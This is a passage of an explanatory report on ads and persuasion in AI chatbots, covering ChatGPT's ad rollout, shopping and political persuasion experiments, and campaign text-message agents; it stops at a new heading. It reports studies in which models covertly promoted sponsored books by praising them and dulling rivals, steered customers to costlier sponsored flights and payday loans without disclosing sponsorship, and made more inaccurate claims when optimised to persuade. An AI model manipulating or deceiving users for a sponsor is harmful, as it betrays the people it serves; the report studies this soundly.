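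Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day the ad test began, after two years as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the essay she then wrote for The New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

Hitzig objects to building ads on what people have told ChatGPT, though she doesn't consider ads immoral and accepts that AI is expensive to run. Users have confided medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, and she thinks advertising based on this material could manipulate them, according to Futurism. She also doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*).

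As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has so far kept to the wording of its main promises while expanding what advertisers can do. In February an advertiser could pay for views of an ad box matched to a conversation. By November it could also target its own list of customers, pay for clicks, appear beside a picture while ChatGPT was generating it, and send people on to an agent. OpenAI had announced that it would add formats and ways to buy, so this isn't a betrayal, but such gradual growth makes Hitzig's prediction hard to dismiss.

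Earlier advertising companies also made promises about trust. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that in 2011 Facebook settled with American regulators over its privacy promises, and that a quiz app later collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It suggests judging OpenAI by what it does when its revenue target becomes harder to reach. By August OpenAI was well behind its target of $2.5 billion for the year. If ad revenue had grown steadily from nothing in February to a rate of $1 billion a year in August, it would have totalled less than $300 million.

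### What advertisers get for their money

OpenAI has published little about whether the ads work. In August it mentioned one online shop that had made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, those $3 leave 90 cents of gross profit, so it lost 10 cents on each $1 of advertising. If it keeps 50 cents, it gained 50 cents. Some of the buyers would probably have come anyway, so the true return is probably lower. OpenAI also chose this example from tens of thousands of advertisers.

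The evidence on unpaid links in ChatGPT's answers is better. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, covers 973 shopping sites with combined revenue of more than $20 billion. It compares over 50,000 purchases by people who came from ChatGPT with 164 million from established channels such as search and email. Less than 0.2% of the sites' visitors came from chatbots, according to Frankfurt School's *New study* (2026).

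Visitors from ChatGPT were not unusually keen to buy, even though they had already discussed what they wanted. PPC Land reports that visitors from Google's unpaid results were about 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links, which earn other websites money for sending customers, were 86% more likely. A visit from ChatGPT also brought in less revenue than one from Google's paid or unpaid results. Of the channels compared, ChatGPT did better only than paid ads on social media.

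The data run from August 2024 to July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, and the results improved during that year. Paid ads may also attract different people than links in an answer do. But the study casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot's recommendation is already irresistible. People may ask ChatGPT which tent to buy and then look up prices and reviews elsewhere, in which case the study would credit another channel with a sale that ChatGPT had influenced.

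Weak returns limit the harm these ads can do for now. They also give OpenAI a reason to make the ads more persuasive, because advertisers will pay more per click if more clicks become sales. OpenAI could do this honestly, by matching people with better products. The fall in price from $60 to $15 suggests that advertisers weren't willing to pay a premium just to appear in ChatGPT.

### Other companies' chatbots

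Other companies put ads beside AI answers before OpenAI did. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with them in 2024, and Microsoft added them to its Copilot chatbot a few months later. Schneier and Sanders also list Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and Google's conversational search feature, AI Mode.

Google sells ads in its search engine, but in January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced its own ad plans, it said that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). That statement is much weaker than a promise to keep ads out. Google can wait more easily than OpenAI can because its search advertising already covers its costs.

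Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's exchanges with Meta AI to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. This lets Meta profit from the conversations without putting ads in the chatbot's answers, but it uses the same kind of confidences that worried Hitzig. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot. If that meant paying for a place in the answer itself, it would be close to what Altman called catastrophic.

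Anthropic has pledged to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and has built a marketing campaign around the pledge. Its commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl showed a therapist interrupting his advice to promote a dating site, and a fitness trainer recommending insoles that make people taller. AdExchanger reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users increased by 11% after the game. Shomair found the commercials funny but said they didn't resemble ChatGPT's ads, which is true of the ads that appear in labelled boxes.

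The response suggests that some people will choose a chatbot partly because it has no ads, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to be careful. That reason may be weak, since ChatGPT later passed a billion weekly users with ads in place. Companies that sell ad-free chatbots have incentives too. Anthropic has no advertiser to please when someone asks Claude about tents, but it still earns more when a subscriber stays.

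## A shopping experiment with a chatbot that promotes products

OpenAI promises that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what might happen without such a promise. They told AI shopping assistants to promote particular e-books, which more than doubled the share of people who chose those books. Most of the people who chose them didn't notice the promotion.

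### Five versions of a bookshop

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. They could browse 5,495 well-rated titles, costing about $3 to $10, and pick one to receive afterwards. A fifth of the books that each person saw were sponsored. The researchers picked these at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

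- Search placement: a search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Active persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside promoted books.
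- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had to promote the sponsored book without anyone noticing, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

Each chatbot user got one of five models at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after learning the truth |
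|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot raised the share of people who picked one by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, changing the choice of about one shopper in three. All five models had this effect, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable.

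The paper's headline result is that persuasion nearly tripled the rate for search. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbot's advantage, because putting sponsored books at the top of the search page had hardly any effect, whereas a real search engine would match its ads to what people wanted. The comparison with chat placement is fairer, and the effect is still very large.

Participants who used the persuasive chatbot rated their experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as those who used the neutral one. A shop that ran this as an A/B test would see sponsored choices more than double with no loss of satisfaction, and would probably launch the persuasive version.

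### How the models promoted books

Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. Under active persuasion, the models almost always praised the sponsored book more warmly and wrote 67 more words about it on average. They often tied it to the reader's stated tastes or cited its popularity. They also made claims about its reception that nobody could check against the catalogue, but they rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false.

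The models also talked down the other books. They added caveats, such as a warning about slow pacing, or described a book in one flat sentence that gave no reason to read it. These two tactics were most strongly linked to people choosing the sponsored book, followed by appeals to personal taste. Unverifiable praise and false claims were not reliably linked to that choice. The models chose their own tactics, so these links don't prove that any one tactic worked. For instance, a hesitant reader might prompt more caveats and also be easier to steer.

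This fits the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that manipulative tactics did not consistently change more minds. It also makes the behaviour hard to police, because every sentence in a dull description can be true. A reader who sees only that description can't tell that the chatbot would have made the book sound exciting if someone had paid.

### Whether "Sponsored" labels protect shoppers

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the labels may have helped somewhat, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of 1 point. The two groups took part about two weeks apart, which makes this comparison less reliable than those within a single test. Even with the warning and labels, the rate remained far above the 26.8% for the neutral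 chatbot.

Labels did make people better at spotting the promotion, raising detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books despite the labels. But participants who reported no bias were never asked which books the chatbot had favoured, and some of them may have seen the labels without thinking of an openly sponsored recommendation as biased.

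Other studies have had similar results. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Half of those who received labelled ads did not notice any advertising language, according to the researchers' account in The Media Online. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI did not measurably change their trust.

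One likely reason is that a label marks a product, while the persuasion happens throughout the conversation. In the bookshop, the label appeared beside the sponsored book, but nothing marked the faint praise for the other four. Ads in ChatGPT are easier to label because they sit in a separate box below the answer. OpenAI can still change the label, though. In June 2026 it replaced "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right-hand side, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026).

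### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people steered by a chatbot kept their book as often as anyone else. But it also shows how little most participants cared about the book they chose, since they preferred $1 even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

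The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in each of the three persuasion groups. Under active persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book gave it up, while five switched the other way. The share also fell by 3.2 points among users of the neutral chatbot, so part of the reaction was probably to the hidden sponsorship itself. It barely changed among people who had used the search page.

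The drop was just as large in the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship from the start. Apparently they learned only from the explanation afterwards, not from the labels, that the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

### When hiding the persuasion pays

Concealment cut detection accuracy from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also cut sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. Sellers lose some sales by hiding the promotion, because avoiding suspicion required the models to make less use of the tactics that seemed to work, especially dull descriptions of rival books.

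Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when a shopper notices. Suppose the seller earns $1 each time someone picks a sponsored book and loses c dollars each time someone spots the promotion. Using detection accuracy as a rough measure of how many people spot it, the average profit per shopper is

active persuasion: 0.612 − 0.179c

concealed persuasion: 0.407 − 0.095c

Concealment is more profitable for the seller only if c is above about $2.40. Below that, the seller earns more by promoting products openly, even though more people notice. But $2.40 is only the profit on two or three more books, so c could exceed it if a shopper who feels tricked never comes back.

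If a label protects the seller from any penalty, labelled persuasion earns 55.5 cents per shopper whatever c is. That is always more than concealment earns, and more than unlabelled persuasion earns once c exceeds about 32 cents. A fine for hidden sponsorship could therefore make honest labelling the most profitable option. But if shoppers leave whenever they notice promotion, labelled or not, a label makes more of them notice and leave. Labelled persuasion then earns less than concealment once c exceeds about 58 cents. This second kind of loss is plausible, since nearly half of consumers in a poll reported by Fortune (2026) believed that ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility. However, people often put up with things they complain about in polls.

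A platform could also adjust how hard its chatbot pushes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, propose an auction that gives each advertiser a strength, from 0 (left out of the answer) up to a level that produces highly promotional language. The platform looks for the combination of strengths that maximises

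V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N + V_U

where V₁ to V_N are the values of the answer to the N advertisers and V_U is its value to the user. AI models estimate all of these. The idea is that pushy answers annoy users, which lowers V_U and limits how far the platform goes. The bookshop casts doubt on that safeguard, because active persuasion didn't lower people's ratings of the experience. If the estimate of V_U reflected ratings like those, the system would have little reason to hold back.

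### What models do with a gentler instruction

Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to persuade, and in the unlabelled versions also told them that participants had consented to deception. A model might be less willing to mislead ordinary customers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, only suggested to 23 models that they favour certain airlines, and had simulated customers ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, but 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

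On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves.

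View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, objects that the models were only following instructions, that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that richer travellers may reasonably pay more. These are fair points about the main test, but they don't explain all the results. The models still recommended the more expensive ticket 21% of the time on average when a customer could afford only the cheaper one. The researchers also tested sponsored payday loans, which charge very high interest and can trap borrowers in debt. Co-author Ryan Liu told Yashee, in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI*, that all but one model recommended these loans to people in financial trouble more than 60% of the time.

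Asking for a neutral comparison table may protect customers better than labels do. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test but had the customer ask for such a table first. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero in two OpenAI models. A table works well for flights because it puts the prices side by side. It would probably help less with novels, and Maier and colleagues warn that it doesn't solve the problem of harmful products. Customers also have to suspect something to ask for a table, and few people in the bookshop did.

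Even a clearly labelled ad can affect a model's advice. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. Adding a labelled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from the model that writes the answer, and this result is a good reason to do so.

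Salvi and colleagues suggest making such a separation mandatory, but an assistant that also asks the questions could still influence the recommendation through what it chooses to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this problem with simulated shoppers. Suppose a sponsored laptop has a long battery life and a poor screen. An assistant that asks only about battery life can pass truthful answers to an unbiased recommender, which will then choose the sponsored laptop for someone who cares more about the screen.

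### From e-books to real shops

Nobody has shown that a real platform instructs its general assistant to push sponsored products this way. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, and that merchants who want a salesperson should use a separate agent with a clearly disclosed commercial role. OpenAI's sponsored agents already nearly fit that description, and the labelled version of the bookshop is probably the best available guide to how persuasive such agents could be.

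People were also easy to steer in the bookshop, because a poor choice mattered little to them and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop or a pension would have more reason to check other sources and would be free to do so. Each person shopped only once, so the experiment can't show whether regular customers would come to trust the chatbot's advice more or less.

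Other limits of the experiment suggest that the effect could be larger in practice. The experiment assigned sponsorship at random, but real advertisers would aim their products at people likely to want them. The models also received only written instructions, while a shop could train its chatbot on sales data.

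## Chatbots that argue for a candidate or a policy

American campaigns still spend most of their advertising money on television, where every viewer of an ad gets the same message. A chatbot can talk with one voter for ten minutes and answer each objection as it comes up. Chatbots changed about a third of choices in the bookshop experiment, but few of those shoppers cared much about their book. People hold political opinions more firmly, and a campaign needs any change to last until they vote.

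### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 LLMs for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). The researchers gave the model a position on one of 707 issues and told it to persuade the participant. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

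The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that no chatbot had tried to persuade. They also varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person. The table combines their main results with the baselines in Hackenburg and colleagues' accepted *Science* manuscript.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Extra effect (points) |
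|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | +2.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion (open models) | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion (commercial models) | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | +0.4 |

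Training mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The newer version dates from 27 March, so it may well be GG, the somewhat sycophantic model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its April update. Nobody has shown that flattery made it more persuasive, and it also made far more factual claims when told to use evidence.

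Personal information helped very little, even when the model knew a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is some comfort to anyone worried about propaganda built from personal files. But a chatbot doesn't need a file to respond to what someone has just told it, and in the British experiment conversation itself added far more than personal information did. (Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction either, but their study was much smaller.)

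### A reward model for changing minds

The reward model brings the experiment close to the one Barnes imagined, in which a developer pays for millions of chats and asks people afterwards what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. They used 56,283 conversations, about 0.2% of the number Barnes had in mind. Like Chai's filter, the system then sent the reply that scored best, in this case out of at least 12.

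The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help or safeguards. The gain was much smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference.

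The researchers trained the reward model only on what people reported minutes after a conversation. When they contacted people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. But those people had talked to the chatbot before the reward model existed, so the follow-up didn't measure whether the extra persuasion from the reward model lasted.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward a very small Llama model for moving a listener towards a claim, and the model became significantly more persuasive. But the listeners were other language models, and people might be harder to persuade.

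### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including ones based on storytelling, moral values and the careful listening that some canvassers use. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to moral values and careful listening did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

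An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 of these claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

- For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it had instructions to use facts, and 78% when it had other instructions.
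- The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.
- The newer version of GPT-4o was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, people moved 15.9 points on average. The chatbots made about 22 checkable claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

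The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more evidence starts including less certain claims.

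Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that it had lied to them. A campaign that rewarded its chatbot for changing opinions could therefore deceive voters without meaning to.

Facts may not always be the best tactic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 changed the minds of 11% of people with it and 20% without it. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition, and conversations with such appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion. Persuading people may therefore not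 always make a chatbot less accurate, but a campaign would have to test its own model to find out.

### Moving voters between candidates

Changing someone's view of a tax policy is easier than getting them to vote for the other party. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the harder task in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. They ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

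In the American experiment, more than 2,000 participants talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland, people who had favoured the other side shifted more, by roughly ten points. One possible reason is that most Americans already had firm opinions of both candidates.

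These are points on a 100-point scale, not votes. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris moves from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may change their vote. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that share applied to the pro-Harris chatbot, a shift of about 1.3 points would remain.

The Spokesman-Review reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the difference comes from imbalances in the models' knowledge. If a model has learned fewer sound arguments for one candidate, telling it to be truthful doesn't supply the missing ones. Two campaigns could therefore use the same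 chatbot with the same instructions and mislead voters to different degrees.

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that the American shift was larger than the effect of video ads. The comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues took the figure for ads from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and an ad in the same study. A campaign video of up to a minute raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

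Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Its main advantage was speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

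Participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations in October than in March, but in October it would have to compete with everyone else for voters' attention.

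### The cost of a persuaded voter

Every participant in these experiments had already agreed to take part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include that cost. In a survey experiment with an older model, a chatbot and a video each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points after five weeks. The cost of each lasting change is then

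cost per persuaded voter = k / (e × s)

where k is the cost of reaching one person, e is the effect measured in the survey, and s is the share of that effect that survives in real life. For both methods, e is 0.05.

An online video ad costs about 5 cents per view during an election. People often ignore ads, so Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad would have only 1% of the effect measured in the survey. That gives a cost of $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100 per persuaded voter.

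To estimate the cost of persuading people with the chatbot, the researchers bought Meta ads that invited people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. Assuming the full effect measured in the survey would hold, the cost per person persuaded was $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. It fell to $53 when they offered people $1 to talk, and to $48 when they recruited people on Prolific, a paid survey site.

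The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the two assumptions about s. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The table shows what happens if 14% survives for both methods.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded voter, original assumptions | Cost per persuaded voter if 14% survives |
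|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

A conversation with an unpaid user costs about 74 times as much as an ad view. If the two are equally persuasive in a survey, the chatbot is the better buy only if it keeps at least 74 times as large a share of its effect beyond the survey. Chen and colleagues' assumptions imply a share 100 times as large. But if ads keep 14% of their effect, a chatbot that kept all of its effect would have a share only about seven times as large.

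Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. On the tuition question, the chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the video, which would lower the break-even point from 74 to 49. On the minimum wage, they were about 2.3 times as persuasive as an ad from the earlier study, which would lower the break-even point to 32. Both calculations assume that a chatbot's effect fades as quickly as an ad's.

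A conversation with a chatbot probably keeps more of its persuasive effect outside a paid study than an ad does, because someone who writes back has at least read the message, while a person can leave the room during a video. But Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants did, so it is optimistic to assume that none of the effect is lost.

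Getting people to talk was the bigger difficulty. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and, on the original assumptions, persuade 57,000 people. This would cost about $4 million at the trial's prices, a tiny sum in a $12 billion election cycle. Prices would rise well before a campaign reached that many people, but the small number of people willing to talk seems to limit campaigns more than money does.

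The phrase "persuaded voter" overstates the result, because the experiment measured support for a tuition policy. Many people who change their minds about tuition will still vote for the same party.

### The case that mass persuasion is hard

Joshua Kalla, who worked on both of these chatbot studies, had earlier written one of the best-known papers on how little campaigns achieve, with David Broockman. They combined 40 field experiments on American general elections with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. If an ad can move opinion by 13 points in a survey while campaign contact changes almost no votes in real elections, a chatbot's success in a survey is also weak evidence that it would change votes.

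*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites further evidence from two experiments on political ads. In the first, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. The second removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no detectable effect on their turnout or their opinions of the candidates.

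Simon and Altay argue that generative AI did not have the dramatic effects on the 2024 elections many people had predicted. Voters already had party loyalties and group identities, and campaigns struggled to get their attention. Politicians' willingness to lie mattered more than anything AI produced. Simon and Altay also think the focus on AI distracts from more serious threats to democracy, such as preventing people from voting.

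The experiments with chatbots avoid most of these obstacles. Researchers paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A campaign's chatbot is openly partisan, which may reduce its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased.

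There are good reasons to think chatbots could still affect elections. Many of the field experiments tested brief contacts, and Broockman and Kalla themselves found that longer doorstep conversations could reduce prejudice for months. Reducing prejudice is different from changing someone's vote, but the result shows that conversation can do things that ads cannot. The 2024 evidence is also getting old. Kalla's team found chatbots about as persuasive as ads in its first study and clearly more persuasive less than a year later. And changing a few thousand votes can be enough to decide a close election.

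The most worrying reply concerns chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general assistants every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay them to start. The company that runs such an assistant could influence them without buying ads. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that these companies could gain power, for instance by deciding which positions their models will argue for. None of these experiments shows a company doing this, but the models took sides when asked. In their two studies, Chen, Kalla and Le record only one conversation in which a model refused to argue for its assigned position.

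The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for campaign chatbots, which have to find an audience, but weaker for assistants that already have one.

### Text-message chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used persuasive chatbots in 2026, mostly by text message. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one company, Convos, which trains an agent on the candidate's biography, policies and events, all supplied by the campaign. The agent texts voters first and then answers their questions. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in the first message that voters are talking to AI.

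Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A rival, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

The best-documented case is the election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court earlier in the year. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than a million voters in support of Chris Taylor, and that the chatbot had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. That is about 1% of the voters texted, close to the rate Chen and colleagues got from their ads on Meta. If one conversation in twenty changed a vote, as their model assumes, the chatbot won Taylor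 about 500 votes. She won by a large margin, so it almost certainly didn't decide the race.

The agent may have been useful in other ways. Voters could ask it about election details as well as policy, and an agent that answers within 30 seconds in any language can replace many volunteers.

Republicans were generally keener on AI than Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), but in April a Republican operative still described agents that would persuade voters by phone as a future development. By May, chatbots were texting candidates' talking points privately to voters, Deseret News (2026) reports. Private messages are harder for outsiders to study than television ads. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become public until 2027 or later.

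The published figures measure conversations, not changed votes. Campaigns face the same problem when they try to improve their chatbots, because they can see who replied and for how long but not how anyone voted. Javaid reports that Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that some people talk to the firm's agent for hours. If a company trained its agent to produce more conversations like these, it might get one that is good at keeping keen supporters talking.

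An agent could collect better data by asking people at the start and end of a conversation whom they support. In the first half of 2026, Vector Political had about half as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran much of this research, doesn't share most of its transcripts, partly because anyone with both the transcripts and participants' changes in opinion could train a more persuasive model.

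## AI in state influence operations

A government that spreads propaganda abroad may never find out whether it changed anyone's mind, whereas an election campaign eventually learns whether it won. Governments still pay for influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shape opinion, and AI now makes the writing much cheaper. Chatbots are also a new target for these operations, because many people ask them about wars and politicians, and some of their answers come from the web.

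### The cost of a propaganda post

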